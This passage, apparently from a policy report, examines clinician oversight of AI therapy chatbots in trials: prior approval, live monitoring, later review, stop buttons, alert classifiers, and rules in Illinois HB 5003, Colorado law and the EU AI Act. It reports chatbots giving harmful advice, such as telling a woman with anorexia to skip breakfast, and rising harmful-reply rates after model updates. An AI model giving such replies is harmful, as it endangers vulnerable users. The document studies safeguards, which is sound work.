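The dangerous replies should appear in otherwise excellent conversations, where a language model's errors are hardest to expect. The set should also include people who deny being suicidal when asked, or only hint at it, as some of the simulated teenagers in *SAFE-Teen* did. A good result would still overstate how well the psychologist will do in routine work, because people look harder when they know they are being tested. The researchers could keep adding an occasional planted transcript to the real ones, provided they revealed it before anyone telephoned a participant.

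Researchers could find out fairly cheaply whether such practice works better than a lecture. They could randomly assign clinicians to a general course, practice on the system's own failures, or no training, and then have them all review the same transcripts. The three trials of trained physicians did not compare kinds of training, so the bill's preference for specific training remains plausible but unproven. Meanwhile, an IRB can ask for a test at the end of the training, which would at least identify a psychologist who misses half of the planted errors.

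### When the model changes halfway through

Suppose the company replaces the language model with a newer version in the sixth month of the trial. The psychologist's knowledge of suicide, anorexia and the emergency procedure still applies, as does the general list of failures to look for. But the failure rates came from tests of the old version, and the practice conversations show how that version behaved, so the psychologist may now be watching for the wrong things.

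Newer doesn't necessarily mean safer. Stamatis and colleagues gave three successive OpenAI models the same prompts, designed to find out whether a model would produce harmful content. These were the shares of harmful replies:

| Subject of the prompts | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 12% | 44% | 29% |
| Eating disorders | 18% | 58% | 54% |
| Substance use | 31% | 54% | 45% |

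The researchers ran the models without any standing instructions, so a therapy system built on one of them might do much better. But a psychologist who had learned from GPT-5 to expect harmful replies to fewer than one in five of the eating disorder prompts would have seen them in response to more than half after the update. All three models scored close to 100 percent on two other safety tests, so if the company had repeated only those tests, it would have reported no change.

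The system's standing instructions also affect how it fails. When Mock and colleagues added instructions that gave the user's age and told the chatbots to focus on safety, the overall failure rate fell from 43.3 to 24.9 percent. Failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54 to 15 percent, but failures to respond to indirect suicide risk stayed at 52 percent. The company could therefore change the system's weaknesses considerably without changing the model. A trainer who knew only that "safety improved" would mislead clinicians about risks that had not fallen, such as missed signs of indirect suicide risk.

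The alerts may need new tests too. A classifier like Ash's processes only what users write, so a new conversational model can affect it only by changing what they write. If the new model's replies include fewer questions about mood, participants will make fewer explicit statements, and the classifier will have less to detect.

HB 5003 does not mention updates. Read naturally, its rules require new safety tests and new training for a substantially different version, although a company could argue that it is still the same system. If the protocol names the version, replacing it is clearly a protocol change, which the researchers must record, but if the protocol says only "the company's chatbot", an update might go unrecorded.

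The protocol should name the model version and the standing instructions, and freeze both by default. Freezing them makes the results easier to interpret, because otherwise participants who joined in January and in July have received different treatments. If the company rents its model from another firm, it needs that firm's written promise to keep the version available until the last participant finishes.

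Freezing the system completely would be a mistake, though, because it would leave known faults in place for the sake of tidy data. After the night when the system told the woman to skip breakfast, the company may have a correction ready within days. The researchers should pause the system for the participants at risk, repeat the safety tests on the corrected version, get the IRB's approval and record the date of the change. The psychologist doesn't have to repeat the whole course, but they need to see which test results changed, including any that got worse, and practice on conversations with the new version before any participant talks to it.

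## Supervision before, during and after the AI speaks

The trial protocol determines when a clinician sees the AI's replies. Under prior approval, a clinician must approve the AI's advice before the participant sees it. Under live monitoring, a clinician watches the conversation as it happens and can stop it. Under later review, a clinician reads the conversation afterward. HB 5003 doesn't specify which to use, so the researchers who write the protocol and the IRB that approves it decide.

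How much harm each arrangement can prevent depends on how quickly the participant acts. The woman with anorexia read at two in the morning that she should skip breakfast. Prior approval would have kept the advice from her. A psychologist watching live would have seen it when she did and could have corrected it a minute later. Even a psychologist who read the transcript at seven could have called her before breakfast.

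Later review would not have helped the man whom the system encouraged to confront his brother that night, because he had broken his wrist by morning. A live monitor could have stopped him if they had recognized the danger. Only prior approval can prevent harm from a reply that hurts the person as soon as they read it, such as one that tells a woman describing an assault that she may have misread the situation.

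### Prior approval in the g-AMIE study

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google, tested prior approval with AMIE, Google's system for interviewing patients and suggesting diagnoses. Their version, g-AMIE, asks about symptoms and medical history but withholds any diagnosis or recommendation tailored to the patient. A second program checks each reply for such advice and can revise it up to three times before the patient sees it.

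After the interview, g-AMIE writes a structured note and drafts a message giving the patient a diagnosis and next steps. A physician reads both alongside the transcript, edits them, and then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

Actors played the patients in 60 invented cases. They went through each case separately with g-AMIE, an early-career primary care physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to ask questions without giving advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed all the notes and messages without knowing whether a human or the AI had conducted the interview.

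| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Overseer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Favorable rating for overall quality after oversight | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

The comparison probably underrates the clinicians, as Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge. Physicians are used to giving advice when they see fit, and those in the study had no training in withholding it in a text chat.

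Overseeing physicians took about 60 percent as long to review a g-AMIE case as physicians in an earlier study had needed for a full text consultation. At that rate, a physician could oversee roughly eight cases in the time five consultations take. This saves time, but only a modest amount for a system that conducts the whole interview.

It is less clear that the review improved the advice. The overseers thought about 40 percent of the sections they read needed clinically significant edits. Yet when independent physicians compared the advice before and after editing, they found no significant improvement in the diagnoses or treatment plans. The edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse in 21.7 percent of cases and better in fewer than 7 percent. The independent physicians approved of the overseer's final decision in only half of the g-AMIE cases. Some of this may reflect disagreement about the purpose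 of a note, since the overseers often cut g-AMIE's long explanations. Still, a clinician's signature on the advice does not show that the review made it safer.

Prior approval suits diagnosis because a system can ask about a patient's pain and wait to explain it until a clinician has approved the explanation. In therapy, the conversation is much of the treatment. When a system helps a depressed man weigh the evidence that his colleagues despise him, it gives no separate advice that could be held back for review. A clinician would have to approve every reply, and a patient who wrote at two in the morning might wait until eight for an answer.

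A narrower protocol could let the system listen and ask questions freely but require the psychologist to approve specific recommendations, such as what to eat or whether to confront a relative, before the system gives them. That would have stopped both the diet advice and the suggestion about the brother. But the software would have to recognize recommendations, and even people disagree about what counts as one. When three raters labeled 1,309 turns from older AMIE conversations for individual medical advice, they agreed 80 percent of the time. Therapists would probably agree less often about whether "it might help to tell him how you feel" is a recommendation.

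### Live monitoring in the Boston study

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) used live monitoring with real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. Google funded the study, which had no comparison group. Patients chatted with the AI, AMIE, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version of AMIE told them directly about possible diagnoses, as topics to raise at the appointment. Nobody approved that information in advance, so the main human safeguard during the chat was the physician watching it.

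Seven internists served as supervisors. The patient joined a video call and shared their screen, and the supervisor followed the chat with camera and microphone off. The supervisors had learned four stop criteria, which are conditions written in advance that oblige the supervisor to interrupt:

- immediate concern about harm to the patient or someone else;
- significant emotional distress related to the interaction with the AI;
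- potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgment;
- a request from the patient to end the session.

As soon as the chat ended, the supervisor talked with the patient on the same call, answered questions and corrected any errors. This debrief lets a supervisor wait a few minutes to correct a small mistake without leaving the patient misinformed.

Of the 114 patients who began a chat, 100 completed it, and the supervisors stopped no chats for safety reasons. They spoke up three times. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when to seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

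Zero stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent, but hard to reconcile with one much higher. If 3 percent of such conversations needed stopping, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5 percent. The researchers also switched AMIE to a faster language model after 50 conversations because replies had become slow. If the two models are considered separately, each was tested in only about 50 conversations, and the same reasoning allows a rate of nearly 6 percent for either one.

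A rate of 3 percent would be serious in therapy, where people come back repeatedly. Participants in the Therabot trial used the chatbot on an average of 24 days, according to *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. If a participant had one conversation on each of 24 days, and each conversation had an independent 3 percent chance of needing to be stopped, the chance of at least one such conversation would be about even.

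The Boston result can't be applied to therapy, because the researchers excluded patients whose main complaint concerned mental health. Earlier simulations had not tested AMIE on psychiatric problems. One such patient was enrolled because the clinic had recorded a different complaint, and the researchers removed them during the chat. The study also excluded pregnant patients and people who needed emergency care. The participants knew that a physician was watching, which may have made them more cautious than they would have been alone. The data support the claim that serious problems were uncommon among screened patients who knew they were being observed, which is narrower than Brodeur and colleagues' conclusion that conversational AI can be safe for most urgent care complaints.

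This supervision took a lot of physician time, because a physician had to attend each conversation from beginning to end, help some patients set up the call and then conduct the debrief. Patients needed a laptop or desktop computer for the screen sharing, and about 7 percent of those enrolled could not finish because of device problems.

Researchers have also monitored AI therapy live. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a review of 21 studies, describes two examples. Trained counselors supervised VCounselor's replies throughout its sessions. In ExpandXR, which uses AI characters for exposure exercises in augmented reality, therapists observed the characters and could adjust or end the scene. Both systems ran in discrete sessions, which made live supervision possible.

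Therabot's trial gave each participant eight weeks of access and let them choose when to use it. Supervising every conversation live would therefore require a clinician on duty for all 1,344 hours of those eight weeks, and a second clinician ready whenever two participants wrote at once. Participants used Therabot for about six hours each, or roughly 620 hours in all. One full-time clinician could watch that much in about four months if the conversations came one after another during the day.

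Researchers could restrict access to times when a clinician is watching. In *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, a trial with young adults, the researchers switched the chatbot on only for scheduled sessions, to keep the timing the same for everyone. With restricted access, participants would be unable to talk to the AI at two in the morning, which is one of the main attractions of AI therapy, and researchers would not learn what happens when they do.

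### Later review in the Therabot trial

Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth published the Therabot trial in NEJM AI in March 2025. It was the first clinical trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). The researchers enrolled 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating. They gave 106 of them access to Therabot for eight weeks, with daily reminders for the first four, and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

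Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that after four weeks, depression scores on a 0-to-27 scale had fallen by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 points in the waiting group. Symptoms of anxiety and disordered eating also fell more in the Therabot group.

Published accounts disagree about how the team supervised these conversations. The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025) reports that a human reviewed every message before Therabot sent it. Hepburn's *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*, based on an interview with the senior researcher Nicholas Jacobson, describes clinicians and researchers reading the replies after Therabot sent them and contacting the participant to correct anything inappropriate.

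Hepburn's version fits the other evidence better. The team made the 13 corrections mentioned earlier, but it would have had little to correct if a human had approved each reply first. Brodeur and colleagues also describe a team that monitored all replies and contacted participants when one was inappropriate. If the team reviewed replies after they were sent, participants received the bad ones, which matters to anyone who cites the trial as evidence of safety.

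People read all the chats in the trial, and a separate model also checked them for signs of danger so that crises could be handled faster. When it found some, a button for reaching emergency services or a crisis line flashed on the participant's screen, and a member of the care team called or texted them. Therabot kept responding in the meantime.

Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, in addition to making the 13 corrections. About 101 participants used the chatbot and sent some 26,000 messages, an average of 260 each. If Therabot sent about one reply per message, staff corrected roughly one reply in 2,000. The 15 safety interventions could have involved as many as 15 percent of users. They occurred even though the Therabot team had excluded people with active suicidal thoughts or severe depression, while the Boston study had none.

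The trial can't show how much the supervision contributed, because everyone who got Therabot also got staff supervision, and the waiting group got neither. Part of the improvement in the Therabot group may have come from clinicians' phone calls, for example. Researchers would have to compare different levels of supervision to separate its effect from Therabot's, which an IRB might allow for people at low risk.

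Heavier supervision makes this problem worse. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a fully automated therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessment alone. If clinicians had rewritten the chatbots' replies before participants saw them, the trial would have compared the clinicians' rewrites instead of the chatbots' own replies. Reviewing replies afterwards interferes least with what the trial is meant to measure, because most replies reach participants unchanged.

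### Review within minutes or hours

Clinicians may review an AI's replies fifteen minutes or a week after it gives them. The telehealth company Alan lets patients choose to use a medical chatbot called Mo. Vedadi and colleagues report that a general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take over the conversation. When the conversation ends, the physician reviews the whole transcript and writes a summary for the patient. Alan excludes high-risk conversations.

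That description doesn't suggest that replies are held until they are rated, so patients can presumably read a bad one first, but they won't be misled for long. Under the same rule, the woman with anorexia would have had a correction by about a quarter past two, hours before breakfast, but the man might already have been in his car. This approach needs nearly as much staffing as live monitoring because a physician has to be on duty whenever anyone is chatting, though one physician can follow several conversations at once.

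Newer trials of mental health chatbots rely more on software to select what a clinician reads. Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, gave 125 adults with at least mild depression or anxiety a chatbot to use for two weeks. The lead researchers work for Spring Health, which developed the chatbot. A classifier checked the conversations continuously for possible harm to or by the participant, and a clinician reviewed every flagged transcript within two hours.

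The classifier raised ten alerts, and the clinicians decided that none required a phone call. Some participants, for example, had mentioned death in connection with panic attacks or a relative, but not suicidal thoughts of their own. The researchers had excluded anyone with recent thoughts of suicide or self-harm, so they had good reason to expect few real emergencies.

Two hours is a sensible limit for many crises, but it applies only to flagged conversations. This classifier screened for violence, self-harm and abuse, so it would presumably not have flagged a suggestion to skip breakfast.

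In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a pilot of group therapy for students, the chatbot was set up to flag any mention of self-harm or abuse for immediate human follow-up. A person also checked in periodically during sessions, and clinicians could view a log of the chatbot's suggestions. No alerts occurred. The paper describes "continuous human oversight", but explains this as therapists being able to monitor the exchanges. Therapists with access to a conversation may not be reading it, so an IRB should ask whether a protocol commits them to reading the exchanges or only gives them access.

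Many trials have had less supervision than this. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe only seven of their 21 systems as having some form of human oversight during use, and for one of those seven, the research team merely stayed in contact with participants. They think reading every interaction, as the Therabot team did, is unlikely to work at scale, and suggest having software select conversations for human review. That is reasonable for a product in wide use, but a trial team can learn what the software misses only by reading everything.

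### Supervision that loosens in stages

Supervision can also become lighter as experience accumulates. For example, an AI system might prescribe acne creams without a doctor's visit, with a physician approving every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians would review the decisions afterward, and from then on they would check only a weekly sample.

Under the schedule, physicians first approve each output in advance, then review all of them afterwards, then review only some. If the physicians in the Boston study found no bad prescription among the first 100, the true rate could still be about 3 percent. After the move to later review, around 12 of the next 400 patients might then receive a bad prescription before a physician looked at it. This risk may be acceptable for an acne cream, which a patient can stop using when the physician calls, but it would not be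 acceptable for advice to someone who is suicidal.

The Boston researchers staged their trial more cautiously. After the first ten patients, they paused recruitment and read all the transcripts and other data to check that the supervision was working before continuing. They kept the live monitoring afterward, so the pause was a chance to tighten the rules rather than a step toward relaxing them.

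A therapy trial could loosen supervision too, but the protocol should first require a minimum number of conversations about each serious danger. Safety tests could supply some of them before enrollment. The number of participants is a poor basis for this decision. If one conversation in 100 involves suicide risk, the first 100 will include about one, which reveals almost nothing about how the system would handle other such conversations. The protocol should also return supervision to the first stage whenever the company changes the model.

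In simulations by Min and colleagues, the assistant often failed to follow up on an earlier crisis. This is a reason not to loosen supervision of each participant over time, for example by watching the first few sessions and then only a sample. If supervision relaxed after the second week, the fewest people would be reading when that kind of failure becomes possible.

### Colorado's synchronous rule

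Under Colorado's 2026 law, a clinician in ordinary practice may let an AI system communicate therapeutically with a client only through "synchronous, real-time interaction" among the clinician, the system and the client. The text published by the Colorado General Assembly defines "synchronous" as interactions that happen simultaneously, with active participation between the client and the clinician, and expressly excludes reviewing an interaction after it has occurred. The rule is different for treatment plans and therapeutic recommendations, which an AI system may generate if the clinician reviews and approves them.

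The law therefore requires prior approval for plans and sets a stricter rule than live monitoring for conversation. The table shows how the law would treat the designs described above if a Colorado therapist used them with clients outside research.

| Design | What the clinician does | Is it synchronous? |
|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | Approves the advice after the interview | No, though it suits treatment plans |
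| AMIE in Boston | Watches silently, then talks with the patient | Doubtful, because the clinician takes no part in the chat |
| Mo | Rates each reply within 15 minutes | Probably not |
| Therabot, in Hepburn's account | Reads replies afterward and corrects them | No |
| ExpandXR | Observes and controls the exercise | Probably |

In the Boston design, a physician watches every word and can stop the chat at once, which protects the patient about as well as anyone can without approving each reply. Oddly, that physician might still break the law under Colorado's definition by staying silent. Legislators may have wanted the client to have a relationship with a human and not just protection from the software, which is a respectable aim. But the definition makes the AI system an aid in a human therapist's session, so a clinic would save little or no clinician time by using it.

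Because the law exempts research, a Colorado hospital could run a trial in which clinicians review the AI's conversations afterward. Even if the trial went well, the hospital could not offer its clients the treatment in the form it had tested. Even FDA clearance would not change this for a system that treats depression. Researchers who want results that Colorado clinics can use would have to test the system with a therapist taking part, and they would then learn little about how it performs alone. The legislature would do better to treat the synchronous rule as provisional and revise it if trials show that prompt later review is safe enough.

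### Which form fits a duty to answer for all care

HB 5003 makes the clinician responsible for "all care". On the fairer reading defended earlier, the clinician has to oversee the care and correct it, but doesn't have to approve every reply in advance or guarantee each sentence. To explain or correct a conversation, the clinician still has to know about it. A protocol in which the psychologist sees only the conversations that software flags doesn't meet the duty, because the unflagged conversations are also care. Weekly samples fail for the same reason. They may be enough for a proven product, but a trial is run because the product is unproven.

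Later review can meet the duty if a clinician or trained assistant reads every conversation before the participant is likely to act on it. Advice about breakfast, for example, must be reviewed by early morning. Dangers that develop within minutes need an automatic alarm and someone on call who can stop the system. Even these measures together would not have protected the man with the broken wrist, because no alarm went off. A psychologist can honestly answer for that failure if the consent form told participants that nobody reads their messages as they write them.

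Live monitoring and prior approval are justified in narrower circumstances. An IRB could require a clinician to watch the first sessions of a new system, or all sessions with people at high risk, and have the researchers schedule those sessions during the day. It could require prior approval for treatment plans and recommendations about food, medication or confrontations, which can usually wait a few hours. Requiring approval for every reply would protect participants most, but it would also replace the treatment the trial is supposed to test.

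Even the cheapest acceptable arrangement needs someone to start reading before dawn every day for as long as anyone is enrolled. The sponsor should pay for this as a trial cost. If it won't, the researchers should switch the system off at night and tell participants whom they can call instead.

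## When a clinician must intervene and what power that takes

A psychologist who finds a dangerous reply from the AI system has to act on it. HB 5003, in the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, requires the clinician to "be available to intervene" but doesn't list what an intervention may consist of or give anyone the power to overrule the sponsor or switch the system off. The trial protocol has to specify what the clinician may do and who has those powers.

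### Availability, authority and ability

A clinician is available if an alarm or a colleague can reach them in time and they are free to respond. Authority is the right to give an order that everyone else in the trial must follow. Ability is having the means to carry out the order, such as a login, the participant's telephone number, a working stop button and enough time.

A clinician can easily be available without having the ability or the authority to intervene. The psychologist might be sitting at the computer when the system tells the woman with anorexia to skip breakfast. If only the company can switch the system off, and its support desk doesn't open until nine, the psychologist is available but can't stop it. At another hospital, the psychologist has a stop button, but the contract forbids using it without the company's consent. Both hospitals could claim to meet the bill's wording.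 An IRB could object that participants must also have access to professionals "who can intervene", which suggests more than being reachable, but the phrase doesn't specify whose objections the clinician may ignore.

In many drug trials, nobody at the hospital knows which participants received the drug, and in an emergency the investigator may have to find out. E6(R3), the guideline on good clinical practice, already requires the investigator to be "prepared and capable from the start of the trial" to do this without undue delay (European Medicines Agency edition). An IRB could set the same standard for switching off a chatbot. Before anyone enrolls, the psychologist would have to stop a test conversation at two in the morning while a colleague timed it.

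Under the guideline, the hospital should notify the sponsor if someone's access to a sponsor-run computer system needs changing, so the sponsor normally controls the logins. The hospital should therefore insist on a contract that gives it its own stop button and bars the sponsor from restarting the system without the psychologist's agreement.

### Six ways to intervene

The table lists the possible acts from mildest to strongest. ICH wrote the guideline for drugs, and it doesn't mention the acts in the first three rows, so those rows apply its general rule on care decisions.

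| Act | Who may order it under E6(R3) | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a message | The professional responsible for trial-related care, who must be an investigator or sub-investigator | Other qualified staff may help within their normal work |
| Contact the participant | The same professional | The investigator must ensure adequate care for any harm related to the trial |
| Take over the conversation | The same professional | The protocol should provide for it |
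| Withdraw the participant | The participant, at any time; the investigator, as the protocol provides | The consent form must explain the foreseeable reasons |
| Suspend the system | The investigator, by suspending the site's part in the trial; the sponsor, everywhere | The investigator doesn't need the sponsor's prior agreement but must promptly explain the decision to the sponsor and the IRB |
| Stop the whole trial | The sponsor; the IRB can also end or suspend its approval | The researchers must tell participants promptly and arrange treatment and follow-up |

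The supervising clinician can only ask for the last of these. A sponsor may also set up an independent committee to monitor the safety data, but the sponsor decides whether to follow the committee's recommendations. A psychologist who thinks the sponsor is wrong can suspend the trial at their own hospital, if they are the investigator, and take the matter to the IRB.

A psychologist hired only to cover nights has less power. As a sub-investigator, they could correct messages and call participants, but only the investigator, who may be asleep, can suspend the site's part in the trial. The investigator can delegate tasks, so the protocol should let whoever is on duty suspend the system first and explain afterward.

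The clinician should usually choose the mildest intervention that removes the danger in time. That choice depends as much on what caused the bad reply as on how bad it was. If a system gave diet advice to a participant with a history of disordered eating because it misread one ambiguous sentence, the psychologist probably only needs to correct the reply and call the participant. If the advice came from a standing instruction, the psychologist should suspend the system for every participant with that history before calling any of them.

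The guideline distinguishes stopping the treatment from leaving the trial, so the psychologist can take the woman off the system while she continues to fill in the questionnaires. A participant who values the system may see being taken off it as a punishment for honesty. If people learn that mentioning suicide ends their access, some will stop mentioning it. The consent form should explain that mentioning suicide leads to a telephone call and doesn't automatically end the treatment.

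### Safety concerns

Under HB 5003, a clinician must intervene when "safety concerns arise" or when the system's performance "is inadequate". A safety concern is fairly easy to recognize. The word "concern" sets a low threshold, since the clinician doesn't have to show that anyone has been hurt or even that harm is likely. A protocol can make the threshold more precise with written stop criteria like those in the Boston study.

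A clinician may have to intervene even when the AI system has responded well. If a participant tells the system that he now drinks a bottle of vodka a day, the psychologist who reads this has to act on the danger. Under a similar duty in E6(R3), an investigator who becomes aware that a participant needs medical care for an unrelated illness should tell the participant. Reading transcripts therefore gives clinicians duties they would not have if nobody read them, and researchers should plan for this added burden of close supervision.

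### Inadequate performance

Inadequate performance is much harder to define. The bill's monitoring requirement covers crises, harmful content and "therapeutic errors", but a treatment can fail without any of these. And if a clinician stepped in whenever the system failed to help, researchers couldn't find out whether it works, which is the purpose of the trial.

A workable standard is that the system's performance is inadequate when leaving it alone would expose a participant to harm beyond what they accepted in the consent form. People who join a trial accept that the treatment may not help, but they don't agree to be left to deteriorate or to lose months in which another treatment might have worked.

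A psychologist may need to intervene even when the system's advice is harmless but useless, such as telling a man who can't get out of bed to drink more water and think about a hobby. One such reply doesn't require intervention, because human therapists give bland advice too. But if the system does this for three weeks and never starts the exercises in the protocol, he isn't receiving the treatment he agreed to test, and the psychologist should tell both him and the sponsor about the fault. This is more urgent if he has put off seeing a therapist because he believes he is already in therapy.

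A woman's depression score might not have changed by week four. Researchers should expect some participants like her and need to record her lack of progress, so the psychologist shouldn't rewrite the system's replies to help her improve. But the protocol could guarantee every participant a conversation at week four about other treatments, and she could then decide whether to continue. For participants who get worse, the protocol might require a call within a day if their score rises by five points on the 0-to-27 depression scale used in the Therabot trial. This would work only if the investigator saw the scores promptly. E6(R3) makes investigators responsible for timely review of such data, though a protocol may restrict their access to keep them from learning who received which treatment.

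The hardest case is a system whose reply is correct but cold. Suppose a widower writes that he should have made his wife see a doctor sooner, and the system correctly identifies hindsight bias and asks him to list the evidence against his belief. A good therapist would probably have waited before asking. Most therapists regard the patient's sense of being understood as part of the treatment, so coldness is a clinical fault, but it is also something the trial should measure. If he only seems unimpressed, the psychologist should leave the reply alone so that the problem shows up in his ratings, but if he writes that he feels accused of something, the psychologist should call him.

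None of these three situations would normally be an immediate hazard, so the exception that lets an investigator depart from the protocol wouldn't apply. A psychologist could take over the widower's conversation only if the protocol allowed it. The bill's second trigger therefore has little practical effect unless the researchers write down beforehand what counts as inadequate performance and what the clinician may do about it.

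Some failures are visible only in data from the whole trial. The guideline suggests that sponsors set acceptable ranges in advance for the most important risks. For instance, a sponsor could agree to pause the trial if, in any week, more than one in 500 of the AI system's replies departs from the planned therapy. The monitoring committee judges whether the treatment is helping participants on average, because a clinician who reads transcripts at one hospital can't see the comparison group's results.

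### The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight

European law is more explicit about authority and means. The EU AI Act's main oversight requirements apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. According to guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025), an AI system that is itself a medical device is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. That covers devices above the lowest risk class, probably including software that treats depression.

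Article 14 applies to the provider, the company that develops the system. As set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company must design the system so that the people who oversee it can:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor how it operates;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
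- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

The European Commission's *Article 26* applies to the deployer, which in a clinic would be the hospital that uses the system. It requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If the hospital has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must inform the company and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use.

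HB 5003 requires the clinician to be trained and available, but not to have the authority to intervene or a means of stopping the system. The AI Act requires both but sets no response time, only a general rule that oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Illinois legislators could borrow both requirements from the AI Act by requiring the clinician to be available "with the authority and technical means" to intervene.

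The MDCG warns that human intervention can itself endanger a patient, for example when someone interrupts a highly autonomous surgical device at a critical point in an operation. Interrupting a therapy conversation can also be dangerous, so it matters that the system stops in a "safe state". If a man has just written that he has the pills in front of him and the psychologist presses stop, a blank screen would leave him alone when he most needs help. In a safe state, the screen would show a message that a person is about to call, and a crisis number until the call came.

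Neither article binds the maker or user of a therapy device yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists start dates of December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. Under the original schedule, all the rules would have applied by August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, says that late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. It also says the Commission may limit particular AI Act duties where product law protects people equally well, so the oversight rules for therapy software could be narrower by 2028.

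Even then, much research will fall outside them, because the Act doesn't apply to AI systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A chatbot that a university builds only to study how people talk about grief might be exempt, but the system in the depression trial would not be, because the company hopes to sell it.

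A broader exclusion covers research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The MDCG treats a clinical investigation of a high-risk device as real-world testing and considers it permissible if it follows device law. Osborne Clarke's *EU guidance details how technical and clinical standards converge for AI* (2025) concludes that companies running such studies need not meet the full set of AI Act obligations until they market the product. On that reading, a European trial of a therapy chatbot falls under the device rules described earlier, not Article 14.

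The amendments of July 2026 make this less certain. According to the recitals published by EUR-Lex, they extend the Act's own procedure for real-world testing to products such as medical devices, subject to safeguards, while leaving other laws on such testing in force. The MDCG's guidance predates the change, so a company planning a trial now might reasonably ask whether it also needs the testing plan and official approval in the Act's procedure. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) complains more broadly about legal uncertainty and argues that merely publishing a system can void the research exemptions. A professor who posted the chatbot's code alongside the trial results could face this problem.

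A company that wants to sell its AI system in Europe after August 2028 will have to show that people can oversee and stop the system. A trial with a working stop button is a good place to collect that evidence, so the company has a practical reason to include one without waiting for lawyers to settle what the law requires.

### How much a clinician can read

A stop button is useful only if the clinician notices that something is wrong. In a hypothetical trial, 200 participants each send the system 10 messages a day, and a clinician needs 20 seconds to read each message and its reply. Reading all 2,000 exchanges would take about 11 hours a day, including weekends. Two full-time clinicians could just manage this if they did nothing else.

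The researchers might therefore rely on an automatic alert. Suppose one exchange in 2,000 is dangerous, which is close to the rate at which staff corrected Therabot. Suppose also that the alert flags 90 percent of the dangerous exchanges and 2 percent of the harmless ones, and that the clinician reads only the flagged exchanges and recognizes 80 percent of the dangerous ones among them.

| Daily average | Calculation | Result |
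|---|---|---|
| Dangerous exchanges | 2,000 ÷ 2,000 | 1 |
| Dangerous exchanges flagged | 1 × 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Harmless exchanges flagged | 1,999 × 0.02 | about 40 |
| Share of flags that are real | 0.9 ÷ 40.9 | about 2% |
| Dangerous exchanges recognized | 0.9 × 0.80 | 0.72 |

The clinician would receive about 41 flags a day and could read them in 14 minutes, but 28 percent of the dangerous exchanges would be missed, or about 16 of 56 over eight weeks. The alert would account for 10 of the 28 percentage points and the clinician for the other 18.

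Improving the clinician's review is therefore a better first step than buying a better alert. If the alert caught 99 percent of dangerous exchanges instead of 90, about 21 percent would still get through. If the clinician's recognition rate rose from 80 to 95 percent instead, the figure would fall to between 14 and 15 percent. A second, equally good clinician reading the same flags would take another 14 minutes a day and lower the figure to about 14 percent if the two made their mistakes independently. They probably wouldn't, since both would tend to miss the same subtle replies, but a second reading takes so little time that researchers should try it anyway.

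Clinicians answer for unflagged exchanges as well as flagged ones, so checking flags and reading everything work best together. Full reading alone seems to add little for the time it takes. A clinician who read all 2,000 exchanges and still recognized 80 percent of the dangerous ones would miss 20 percent, only eight points fewer than by checking flags alone, and their attention would probably fade after several hours. If the psychologist checks the flags at once and trained assistants read everything by morning, with the same 80 percent success rate and independent errors, both would miss fewer than 6 percent of the dangerous exchanges. Many of the dangerous exchanges they catch will still reach the participant before anyone sees them.

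E6(R3) requires investigators to have enough time and enough qualified staff to run the trial safely. An IRB could ask for this calculation with the trial's own numbers. A psychologist with a full caseload who commits to reading for 11 hours a day won't have time to do it, and so can't intervene as the protocol describes.

### What interventions do to the results

Each intervention by a clinician becomes part of the treatment being tested, as in the Therabot trial. This distorts the safety results more directly than the measured benefit, because the clinician's job is to prevent the events that would show the system to be unsafe.

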